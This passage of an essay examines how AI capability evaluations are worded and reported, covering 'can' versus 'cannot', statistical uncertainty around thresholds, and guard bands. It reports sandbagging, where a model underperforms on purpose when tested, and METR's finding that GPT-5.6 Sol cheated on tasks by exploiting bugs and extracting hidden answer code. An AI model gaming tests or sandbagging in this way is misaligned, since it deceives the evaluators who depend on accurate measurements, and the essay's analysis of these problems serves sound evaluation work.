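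Repeating a precautionary label has a similar effect. A month after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 in almost the same sentence, again treating it as High without definitive evidence. Both times the label served its main purpose, which was to trigger the safeguards, but readers couldn't tell from it whether GPT-5 was any closer to helping novices than ChatGPT agent had been. It also seems plausible that people would start to ignore the label if every new model got it, though OpenAI's repetition of the sentence is not itself evidence that readers paid less attention.

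A single label can obscure a close result. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI reported GPT-4o's persuasive abilities. The model's text "marginally" crossed the threshold from low to medium risk and its voice stayed in the low range, but the scorecard gave one overall rating of "Medium". Samadi thinks readers may remember the category and forget the qualification, but bases this on a close reading of OpenAI's document and didn't test it on readers.

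None of this is a reason to wait for proof before adding safeguards. A developer can keep the label and update the finding reported under it, as OpenAI did when it moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets". If a later model gets the same label with weaker results, the developer can say so, and readers will know that the evidence has changed but the safeguards have not.

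## Why "cannot" needs more evidence than "can"

A developer that says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability would often prefer to say that the model lacks it, but that is much harder to establish than that the model has it. Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a protected program. If it succeeds on the fortieth attempt, they can say that it managed the task, regardless of the first 39. If it fails 50 times, they have learned only how it performs with their prompt and tools. It might still succeed if someone else worded the request better, gave it a debugger, or tried 5,000 times.

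According to *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016), "John can swim across the river" means that some action is practically available to John that would get him across by swimming if he tried it. "John can't swim across the river" then means that every available action would fail. So one action that works is enough for "can", while "can't" depends on all of them. For a language model, the closest equivalent of an available action is a way of running it, with a particular prompt, set of tools and number of attempts.

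### When a success is a fluke

Even "can" needs a little more evidence than one success. In *Does Success Entail Ability?* (2021), Boylan imagines running into the sea with a surfboard as a great wave rises. If he rides the wave to shore, we seem forced to admit that he was able to, whether he is a brilliant surfer or a fool. But before he tries, "I can surf that wave" is a strong claim. It implies that surfing the wave is within his control, which a fluke wouldn't show.

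Boylan concludes that success doesn't always entail ability, but he accepts two narrower inferences. If someone did something, they were able to do it on that occasion. If someone can't do something, they won't. The second inference makes "cannot" a risky word to publish. Evaluators who write that a model can't break into a program imply that it never will, so a single break-in, even a lucky one, proves them wrong. The claim that it can break in isn't refuted by its next failure.

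To support "can", evaluators need a success that wasn't an accident. They can check by asking the model to repeat the task or by examining how it succeeded. Luck can reasonably explain a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but probably not a working attack with dozens of steps.

### Tests set a floor but no ceiling

When a model completes a task, we know it can do at least that much, so a success sets a lower bound on its capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance.

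Their main example is a security test called CyberSecEval 2. In the original version, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. Without any retraining, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Against an 80% threshold, the model would have fallen 75 points short in the original test and nine points short with better scaffolding and one attempt, but it would have passed with several attempts.

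A capable model might fail for reasons other than poor scaffolding. Barnett and Thiergart also worry about sandbagging, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and underperforms on purpose. Successes can be misleading too, for example when answers have leaked, and a lower bound may not hold under new conditions. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attackers' tasks don't come from it, so the score may not predict how well the model does on them.

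Near misses are especially weak evidence for "cannot". Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that barely fails at every component of a dangerous task. Models can pick up skills from material in their prompts, so a little instruction might be enough for this one to succeed at each component. If a model fails every component badly, we have more reason to think it cannot do the whole task.

### The model that repairs 40 programs

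Suppose a model repairs 40 of the 100 faulty programs in the running example. It doesn't reliably repair software faults, since the threshold for "reliably" is 80. But "the model cannot repair software faults" is also false, because it repaired 40 programs. Logicians call "reliably repairs" and "cannot repair" contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but can both be false. A writer who assumes that one of them must be true will think that rejecting "reliably repairs" commits her to "cannot repair". It commits her only to "the model does not reliably repair software faults", which is true whether the model repairs 0, 40 or 76 programs.

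The mistake is easy to make because many ordinary sentences leave the same kind of gap. *Homogeneity effects in natural language semantics* (Križ, 2019) gives the example "Mr. Benfleet published the books", which is true if he published pretty much all of them. "Mr. Benfleet didn't publish the books" is true if he published pretty much none. If he published half, neither sentence seems true. Linguists call this homogeneity, because each sentence requires the books to be alike in whether they were published. Similarly, "the model solves the problems" seems true if it solves them all, false if it solves none, and neither if it solves only some.

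In an experiment by Križ and Chemla, participants could call a sentence completely true, completely false or neither. They were very consistent about sentences that were clearly true or clearly false, but for the middle cases, most answers were split between "completely false" and "neither". In conversation, if Mr. Benfleet published half the books, the natural reply to "Mr. Benfleet published the books" is "Well, half of them" rather than yes or no.

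Adding "all" removes the gap. "Mr. Benfleet didn't publish all the books" is true if he left out even one. "Reliably" also removes the gap if the writer defines it. If the writer drops "reliably" and says that the model "repairs software faults" or "doesn't repair software faults", the gap probably comes back. Both sentences are generic, meaning they are about software faults in general, and Križ argues in *Musings on Homogeneity and Non-Maximality* that generics have the same kind of gap as sentences with "the books".

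"All" also removes our tolerance of exceptions. Križ and Spector (2020), in *Interpreting plural predication*, explain the tolerance and the gap together. Suppose Mary has ten books to read for an exam. Reading eight or nine would prepare her as well as reading ten, and reading one or two would be as useless as reading none. "Mary read the books" has many candidate interpretations, from "she read every book" to "she read at least one". We discard any candidate that draws a line where nobody cares about the difference, such as "she read at least nine". Two are left:

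- She read at least eight.
- She read at least three.

The sentence is true if both are true, so she must have read eight or more. It is false if both are false, so she must have read two or fewer. If she read between three and seven, it is neither.

We can do the same for the faulty programs. Suppose a model that repairs at least 80 of them can work with light supervision, one that repairs 20 or fewer isn't worth using, and one that scores in between is a helpful assistant. Then "the model repairs the programs" is true at 80 or above, and "the model doesn't repair the programs" is true at 20 or below. Neither statement is true at 40, and neither is true at 76 unless 76 is as good as 80 for the readers' purposes.

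Exceptions seem harder to ignore in a negative sentence than in a positive one. Križ and Spector speculate that this is because the difference between "none" and "some" is more noticeable than the difference between "almost all" and "all". If they are right, readers will accept "the model solves the problems" despite two failures more readily than "the model doesn't solve the problems" despite two successes.

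A few cases can also be enough to justify a positive sentence, depending on its purpose. In an example that Križ and Spector take from the linguist Malamud, Mary drives away from a house with over a dozen windows and then hears that a storm is coming. She can say "the windows are open" even if she left only a few open, because a few will let the rain in. Similarly, "the model breaks into the programs" might be a fair warning about a model that broke into only a few of them.

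Some linguists explain the pattern without a truth-value gap. *An Implicature account of Homogeneity and Non-maximality* proposes that "the kids laughed" literally means that some of them did, and that listeners strengthen this to "all". On this theory, at a score of 40, "the model solves the problems" would be literally true but misleading, and its negation would be false. *Homogeneity in (non)monotonic contexts* (2024) reports an experiment comparing three theories, and the results favoured a version of the truth-value gap. On either theory, the writer of a model report should avoid both sentences at 40 and give the score instead.

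### After fifty failures

"Cannot" is more tempting when the model has never succeeded. Suppose it makes 50 independent attempts to break into a program and fails every time. Its success rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that 50 failures in a row are unsurprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

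(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the test is reasonable evidence that the model succeeds less than about 5.8% of the time under these conditions, but poor evidence that it never succeeds. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time.

Whether a 1% rate matters depends on how many times someone can try. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

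1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. An attacker who can run the model 100 times, and can tell when it has worked, will probably get in. To push the upper bound down to 1%, the evaluators would need 299 failures in a row. For 0.1% they would need nearly 3,000, whereas one genuine success would have been enough for "can".

These figures also hold only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same. If a broken tool made the first attempt fail, it probably made the other 49 fail too, so the 50 failures give evaluators about as much evidence as one. Repeating the same prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it gives little evidence of how the model would do with a better one. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, no number of repetitions with the original setup would have shown what the model could do with the new scaffolding.

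There are several ways to report the 50 failures, and they make different claims.

| Wording | What it claims | Does 0 out of 50 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model did not break in during our tests" | Every recorded attempt failed | Yes |
| "The model rarely breaks in" | It succeeds occasionally | Not quite, since nobody has seen it succeed |
| "We could not get the model to break in with this elicitation" | Real effort with these prompts and tools failed | Yes, if the effort was serious, though a rate of a few per cent remains possible |
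| "The model cannot break in" | No relevant prompt, tool or number of attempts would work | No |

"Rarely does" would fit a model that broke in twice in 50 attempts, whereas "cannot" would be false. But "rarely does" describes behavior rather than ability, so it would also be true of a skilled model that usually refuses.

"Did not in our tests" is the safest wording, but it can be true after one careless attempt. "Could not with this elicitation" implies that the evaluators tried properly, so they should be ready to describe what they tried.

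### When an old failure becomes a claim about AI

Researchers were already overstating the limits of AI systems before today's chatbots existed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that language processing researchers, embarrassed by years of hype, had begun to describe their best systems as less capable than they were. In several of his examples, later writers overstated true reports of failure.

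In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that reading-comprehension systems could be fooled by text added to a passage, even when the added text wouldn't fool a person. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one set of altered passages. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on the same set. Yet in 2020, an award-winning paper still cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers that analysed the weaknesses of language models from the 2021 meeting of a major conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and half covered only BERT, from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96%.

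Other negative claims relied on adversarial tests, which people build by collecting questions that a particular model gets wrong, so that model scores zero. Bowman points out that the same method could produce a test on which a careful human scores zero, because even careful people disagree with the majority on some questions. Such a test can show what kinds of mistake a model makes, but its score doesn't measure what the model can do.

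Bowman thought that understating a model's abilities could easily backfire, even though it might seem the safer error because it may discourage reckless use. A company that sees a system working well will stop trusting researchers who say it doesn't, and may then ignore their correct warnings that it is biased. He also worried that society would be unprepared for more capable systems if researchers kept denying progress. He thought hype could do harm too, and wanted reviewers to hold negative claims to the same standard as positive ones.

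He proposed that anyone who describes a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a model like it. The rule covers only failures because researchers usually make sure that each new generation of models can repeat the last one's successes, but nobody tries to preserve its failures. This adds to the asymmetry between "can" and "cannot", since a claim that models can't do something is more likely to go out of date than a claim that they can.

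*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), first posted in May, has since measured this practice on a large scale. The researchers searched a database of academic publications for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 records they found, 18,574 met their criteria, mainly that the paper tested a named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. The papers covered fields including medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model read each title and abstract and recorded which models were tested and whether the conclusion was about those models or about AI in general. Two people coded a sample by hand, which allowed the researchers to correct for the language model's errors.

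They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about a whole class of models. The odds of an abstract doing so have risen by about 23% a year. In the median paper, the gap between the strongest model tested and the best one available at the time was about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

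The size of that gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to guess when the tests took place. They assumed 180 days before publication unless the paper gave a date. In the 746 papers for which they had both a stated date and a score for the model, the median gap was about a third as large.

The missing dates are a problem for readers too. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 877 of 4,757 (18.4%) gave an evaluation date. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Of 524 papers that tested such a model, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether that mode was on. If a paper omits this information and reports that a model failed at diagnosis, readers can't tell whether simply changing a setting would fix the failure.

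The study doesn't show that the negative findings are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models. They warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no such difference. Their results therefore give no reason to suspect researchers of choosing weak models to report failures.

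Relying on results from an old model weakens a negative claim more than a positive one. If an old model passes a test of diagnosis, "AI can pass this test" remains true when better models come out. But if it fails, "AI cannot pass this test" also covers the better models, which the study didn't test. Naming the model and the date would fix most of this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the most important details, including the exact version and whether reasoning was on, would take about two sentences to report.

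### Does "cannot" require proof?

Someone might reply that this standard is impossible to meet, because no evaluator can try every prompt. If "cannot" required that, nobody could ever say that a model can't do something. We couldn't even say that BERT can't carry out a 32-step attack on a network, though that seems a reasonable claim.

The reply is right that we shouldn't ask for proof of impossibility. "Can't" covers only the relevant possibilities, as the contextual view holds. Mandelkern and colleagues require an action to be practically available to someone now, so on their account John can't swim across the river even if he could after a year of lessons. Likewise, the relevant ways of running a model are those that its users or attackers could plausibly find. These may not include retraining for customers who reach the model only through a company's website, but they do for someone who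 has stolen a copy.

Failures provide some evidence that a model lacks a capability, though not proof. We are confident that BERT cannot attack a network because it struggles with vastly easier tasks, so no plausible prompt would make it able to. 300 failures by skilled evaluators should leave us less uncertain than one failure by a beginner, even though Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't guarantee an upper bound.

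Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this. To judge whether people could misuse a model, they say, evaluators need to consider only what people can get it to do. If evaluators are better at this than any attacker, their failure is a good sign that attackers will fail too. Developers can help by giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart thought that the tests of 2024 fell short of this standard, and that evaluators who could outperform amateurs might not match a hostile state. The argument also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human has found.

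This is a reason to prefer bounded negative claims, which state the conditions under which the model failed. An invented example is: "In October 2026, four security specialists spent three weeks trying to make the model break into a protected program, using a version that doesn't refuse requests, and failed in all 300 attempts." Readers can see how hard the evaluators tried and what they left out. If someone later succeeds with better tools, the sentence is still true and readers know why the result changed.

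A bounded claim can still tell us almost nothing about the model, as in "One person tried for an afternoon and failed." People can also easily drop the bounds when they quote the result, so the writer should put the most important ones in the same sentence as the failure. She can reserve a plain "cannot" for models that fail by a wide margin even with skilled help.

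## Whether the data can tell a near miss from a pass

A model that repairs 76 of 100 programs has missed an 80% threshold on those programs. But the threshold is usually meant to apply to the model's true success rate, the share it would repair of an endless supply of similar programs. That rate could still be 80% or higher. A model with a true rate of exactly 80% would repair 76 or fewer in nearly one test in five, because it happened to get harder programs.

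A confidence interval shows how much this kind of luck could matter. Evaluators calculate a 95% interval by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For success rates, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate P that satisfies

(p̂ − P)² ≤ z² × P(1 − P) / n

Here p̂ is the observed score, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for P gives the two ends of the interval:

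[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model completes 76 of 100 repairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 83%, so its true success rate could still meet the 80% threshold. If it completes 760 of 1,000, the score is still 76%, but the interval narrows to about 73% to 79%, which is good evidence that the true rate is below 80%.

A model can also pass by luck. A score of 84 on 100 programs has an interval of about 76% to 90%, so it isn't enough to show that the model meets the 80% threshold. Any score from 73 to 87 has an interval that includes 80%. A developer who uses the interval to excuse a score of 76 should be equally unsure whether a model that scores 84 meets the threshold.

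*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. Evaluators can detect smaller differences between two models by comparing their answers to each question, but this doesn't work with a threshold, which has no answers to compare.

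### How many programs it would take

To distinguish a true rate of 76% from one of 80%, evaluators need far more than 100 programs. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for the minimum number:

N ≥ [(z₁₋α/2 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

Here p₀ is the threshold, p₁ is the rate we want to distinguish from it, and δ is the gap between them. The significance level α is the risk we accept of finding a difference when the true rate is 80%. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of finding the difference when the true rate is 76%. With a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, we get

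N ≥ [(1.96 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.427) / 0.04]² ≈ 818

Successes come in whole numbers, and correcting for that raises this figure to 843, so the evaluators need roughly 840 programs. With only 100, they would detect the shortfall about one time in five.

Smaller gaps are harder to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of programs needed. Distinguishing 78% from 80% takes about 3,300 programs, and distinguishing 79.6% from 80% takes about 79,000. Few evaluators could run that many, so they will rarely know whether a model that scores 79.6% has a true rate below 80%. Tests of dangerous capabilities can be very small, like OpenAI's test of Astra on 20 browser flaws. If a model succeeded on 16 of 20 tasks, exactly 80%, its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

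These calculations assume that the results are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 faults come from 20 projects, five from each, and that the model nearly always repairs all five or none. The evaluators then have little more information than 20 independent tasks would give, and the interval widens to roughly 54% to 89%. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* accounts for this by replacing n in the Wilson formula with a smaller effective sample size.

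The correction can be large. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, cites work by Miller in which the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score, more than tripled once he allowed for repeated sampling of the same questions. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of tasks to a ninth, so a test of 1,000 programs would be only as precise as one of about 111, and the interval around 76% would again be about 67% to 83%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Messing that typical evaluations understate the standard error by 40% to 60%. If this were true of the test of 1,000 programs, correcting for even a 40% understatement would raise the top of its interval to just over 80%.

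### No evidence of a shortfall

The model's score of 76% is not distinguishable from the 80% threshold, or from 68%. If a report says only that the performance is "not distinguishable from 80%", many readers would take it to mean that the model meets the threshold, which the test hasn't shown.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, warn scientists about the same mistake. In their example, a comparison of heart rates in two small groups finds no significant difference, but the data are also compatible with a difference of more than three beats per minute, which might matter. The groups may be alike, or the study may be too small to detect a difference, so the result doesn't justify reporting that heart rate "did not differ".

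Treating "not distinguishable from 80%" as a pass would reward small tests. A model that succeeds on six of ten tasks has an interval of about 31% to 83%, so it would pass too. Adding tasks would make evaluators more likely to discover that its true rate was too low.

To show that the model meets the threshold, evaluators have to assume that it doesn't and check whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. The textbook *Equivalence and Noninferiority Tests* sets up a test of this kind, in which the assumption to reject is that the true rate is below 95%. For a threshold of 80% and a 5% risk of error, the model would have to repair at least 87 of 100 programs.

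A non-inferiority test is more lenient, because evaluators only have to show that any shortfall from the threshold is smaller than a chosen margin. With a threshold of 80% and a margin of five points, they have to reject the assumption that the true rate is 75% or lower, which takes at least 83 repairs out of 100. A score of 76 is well below that, and even a score of 80, which equals the threshold, isn't enough.

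Evaluators can use an equivalence test to check whether the true rate is within a chosen margin above or below the threshold. Tomek and colleagues explain the usual method, called two one-sided tests. With a threshold of 80% and a margin of five points, evaluators separately test the assumptions that the true rate is 75% or lower and that it is 85% or higher. If they can reject both, each with a 5% risk of error, the rate is close enough to 80% for practical purposes. They can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 75% and 85%.

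If a model repairs 76 of 100 programs, the 90% interval is about 68% to 82%. This result is inconclusive because it doesn't show that the model is equivalent to one at 80%, or that it's different. If the model repaired 7,600 of 10,000 programs, the interval would be about 75.3% to 76.7%, and evaluators could conclude that the model falls short of 80% by less than five points. Readers would take "the model narrowly misses the threshold" to mean this, but a test of 100 programs can't establish it.

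For a useful capability, a non-inferiority test usually makes more sense than an equivalence test, since it doesn't matter if the model scores well above 80%. Both tests depend on the margin. According to Tomek and colleagues, there is no universal rule for choosing one, but it should reflect the smallest difference that matters in practice, and researchers should state it prominently and justify it. Some fields, such as drug testing, have a convention: two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their measured levels falls between 0.80 and 1.25.

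With a wide enough margin, almost any model would pass the non-inferiority test. If the margin is 15 points below the 80% standard, a score of 76 passes because the lower end of its 90% interval, 68%, is above 65%. This shows only that the model probably repairs more than 65% of programs. Calling the model "non-inferior to the 80% standard" makes a modest result sound like a pass, and it would be clearer to give the 65% figure.

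### A margin around the threshold

Engineers and laboratory scientists have methods for deciding whether something meets a limit when measurements are uncertain, and these methods can be adapted to test scores. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, a British standard, counts luck in sampling as part of measurement uncertainty. It also allows for inconclusive results, though it gives no rules for what to do next.

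*Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2012), from a joint committee of international measurement bodies, distinguishes a tolerance limit from an acceptance limit. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, which we can't observe, and the acceptance limit applies to the measured value. In the running example, the tolerance limit is a true success rate of 80%. The acceptance limit is the score at which the evaluators declare a pass, and it doesn't have to be 80.

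If the evaluators set the passing score at 80, they are using simple acceptance, and a score of 76 fails. Simple acceptance is also called shared risk, because a model that scores exactly 80 has up to a 50% chance of having a true rate on the wrong side of the limit. To keep such errors tolerable, people using this rule usually agree on how uncertain the measurement can be. If the evaluators agreed on a margin of three points either way, they would need a little over 700 programs.

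The alternative is a guard band, a margin between the tolerance limit and the acceptance limit. Its width is usually a multiple of the expanded uncertainty U, which is about twice the standard error:

w = rU

If the true rate is 80%, the standard error for 100 programs is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or four percentage points, so U is eight points. With r = 1, the guard band is also eight points wide.

Under guarded acceptance, evaluators raise the passing score by the width of the guard band. The acceptance limit for the repair test becomes 88, so a score of 76 fails by 12 points instead of four. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, puts the risk of a false pass under this rule below 2.5%. A band of 0.83U allows a risk of up to 5%, and one of 3U reduces it to less than one in a million. On a test with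 100 programs, however, a band of 3U would require a score of 104, so evaluators who wanted that much certainty would need a longer test.

Reducing the risk of a false pass increases the risk of a false fail. A model with a true rate of 85% should pass, but it would score 88 or more only about a quarter of the time. Evaluators can reduce both risks at once only by measuring more accurately, which here means using more programs.

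Under guarded rejection, evaluators place the guard band on the other side of the threshold, which makes it harder for a model to fail. JCGM's example is a speeding ticket. If the limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard error of 2%, officers who want to be 99.9% sure a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. For the repair test, the acceptance limit would be 72, so a score of 76 would pass. This rule would suit someone who needs clear evidence of a shortfall before acting, such as a customer who wants to sue the developer for breach of contract. It would be a poor basis for telling readers that the model is reliable.

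ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes. Applied to the repair test, it gives:

- Pass, for a score above 88.
- Conditional pass, for a score from 80 to 88.
- Conditional fail, for a score from 72 to 80.
- Fail, for a score below 72.

A score of 76 is a conditional fail, which means the measured value is on the wrong side of the limit but the true value might not be. This label is more informative than a plain "fail", and the same caution applies to a score of 84. But readers who don't know the rule may not understand "conditional", so a writer should explain it or say that the test was inconclusive.

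ILAC expects laboratories and their customers to agree on the rule before the measurement, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another. The evaluators should also decide in advance what to do about an inconclusive result. They could run more programs and combine the scores, but repeating the test and reporting only the best score would be misleading. A model with a true rate of 76% has about a 20% chance of scoring 80 or more on a test of 100 programs. If it takes five such tests, it has about a two-thirds chance of doing so at least once.

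### The same margin on the other side

Now suppose the 100 tasks are protected programs, and the evaluators want to show that the model can't reliably break into them. A true rate below 80% is now the desirable result, so the model passes if the evaluators can declare it below that danger threshold. Under simple acceptance, a score of 76 passes. Guarded acceptance still makes passing harder, but now does so by lowering the acceptance limit to 72, so a score of 76 fails.

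| Rule | Repairs: score needed to pass | 76 repairs | Break-ins: score needed to pass | 76 break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 80 or more | Fail | Below 80 | Pass |
| Guarded acceptance | 88 or more | Fail | 72 or less | Fail |
| Guarded rejection | 72 or more | Pass | 88 or less | Pass |
| Four outcomes | Above 88 for a full pass | Conditional fail | Below 72 for a full pass | Conditional pass |

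Under guarded acceptance, a score of 76 out of 100 is too low to call the model reliable at repairs and too high to declare it below the danger threshold for break-ins. These judgments are compatible because the score is weak evidence for either claim. The guard band lies above the threshold for repairs and below it for break-ins to protect against the more harmful mistake in each case, in line with the precautionary view.

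We can also choose the width of the band based on how harmful each kind of error is. At the earlier ratio of 19 to one, evaluators should clear the model only if the risk that its true rate is 80% or more is below 5%. ILAC pairs a 5% risk with a guard band of 0.83U, which is 6.6 points here, so they should clear it only at a score of 73 or lower. If they thought every true rate equally likely before the test, a score of 76 would leave about a 15% chance that the true rate is at least 80%, which is three times the 5% limit.

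Google DeepMind's alert thresholds resemble guard bands because they are also set below the level of concern. But a guard band based on U covers only the uncertainty that evaluators included. More attempts would narrow the band without correcting for weak elicitation, as with the 50 failed break-ins.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval can also mislead readers if it is for a different kind of accuracy from the one they have in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model performs on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would perform on all similar questions.

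A model that always repairs the same 76 of a benchmark's 100 programs has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 76%, so it definitely misses an 80% threshold on that benchmark. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, with an interval of 67% to 83%, because a different set of 100 programs might have been easier for it. "The model scored below 80% on our benchmark" and "the test does not show whether the model would repair 80% of similar programs" are both true, and a writer has to decide which one her readers need.

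Running each model several times helps evaluators separate the two sources of uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, gives the example of a set of language models that averaged about 83% on two groups of tasks. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On problems about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, but their scores varied less between questions. More runs would therefore help most with the logic problems, while for the table problems evaluators would learn more from new questions than from more runs.

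Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that they could estimate generalized accuracy more precisely with a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question, much as item response theory does. This method requires extra assumptions about the questions. Generalized accuracy also covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If a customer's programs are quite different, the interval doesn't apply to them, however many programs the evaluators used.

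Scoring errors also add uncertainty, and a larger test doesn't remove them. Evaluators often use a language model as a judge. If the judge approves every sound repair but also a fifth of the bad ones, a model with a true success rate of 76% will score about 81% on average. With 10,000 programs, the interval would be very narrow and entirely above the true rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model's true failure rate is above a chosen limit when the judge makes mistakes. It compares the judge's reported failure rate with an adjusted cutoff to make evaluators less likely to certify an unreliable model. Evaluators still need to know roughly how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction.

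Sometimes people can't agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The model often cheated, exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task didn't allow. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same surrounding software.

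The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. It is also well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

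Suppose a report requires a horizon of at least eight hours, about one working day. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model's estimated horizon is above eight hours, but the interval extends down to five, so the result is inconclusive. If METR excludes the cheating, the whole interval is above eight hours and the model passes. Neither interval includes the other's central estimate, because each is calculated as if its scoring method were correct.

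Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model does the task as instructed, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving those attempts out, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol might require, avoids this problem. However, it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so the interval became very wide. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of software skill, though someone worried about what the model might do to reach a goal would want to know how often cheating worked.

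METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

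## How readers understand approximate claims

Even a writer who knows exactly what claims a score of 76 supports can unintentionally mislead her readers with a round number, a word such as "reliably", or a phrase such as "approaching the threshold".

There seems to be no published experiment on what success rate policymakers, journalists or ordinary users have in mind when they read that an AI model "can" or "reliably does" do something. The nearest evidence comes from studies of prices, drawings, climate forecasts and cancer trials. Applying it to model reports is an inference, since readers may well interpret claims about AI differently.

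### Round numbers and sharp ones

If a friend says she waited 30 minutes for a table, we assume she means roughly 30, but if she says 32, we assume she means exactly that. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) tested this difference on 120 people in the United States. Each participant read 15 short scenes in which someone buys a kettle, a watch or a laptop and tells a friend what it cost, for example "It cost 1,000 dollars". Participants then rated how likely it was that the item had really cost each of ten amounts, five of them round and five one to three dollars away from a round number.

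Participants took sharp numbers such as 1,001 more exactly than round ones, and the difference was too large to put down to chance (p < 0.001). Kao and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of a listener who works out the speaker's goal and the price together:

P(s, a | u) ∝ Σ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g) × P(u | s, a, g)

Here s is the real price, a is whether the speaker thinks it too expensive, u is what he said, and the sum is over his possible goals g, such as giving the exact price or only a rough one. Round numbers take less effort to say, so a speaker who paid $1,001 and only wants to give a rough idea will say "1,000". A listener who hears "1,000" therefore can't rule out 1,001. But a speaker who says "1,001" probably wants to convey the exact price.

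When the researchers removed the alternative goals, their simulated listener took every price literally. With the goals included, its answers correlated closely with the participants' ratings (0.97), although the researchers had tuned two of its settings to those ratings.

If this carries over to model reports, readers will take "the model repairs 80% of the programs" less exactly than "the model repairs 76%". But the experiment covered only very small approximations. Nobody asked participants whether "1,000 dollars" could mean $950, which is like saying 80% for 76%.

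Participants also relied on what they knew about prices. The less plausible a price was for the item, the more likely they were to treat it as an exaggeration. Someone who doesn't know what scores are normal on a software test can't correct for exaggeration this way.

### How straight is "straight"?

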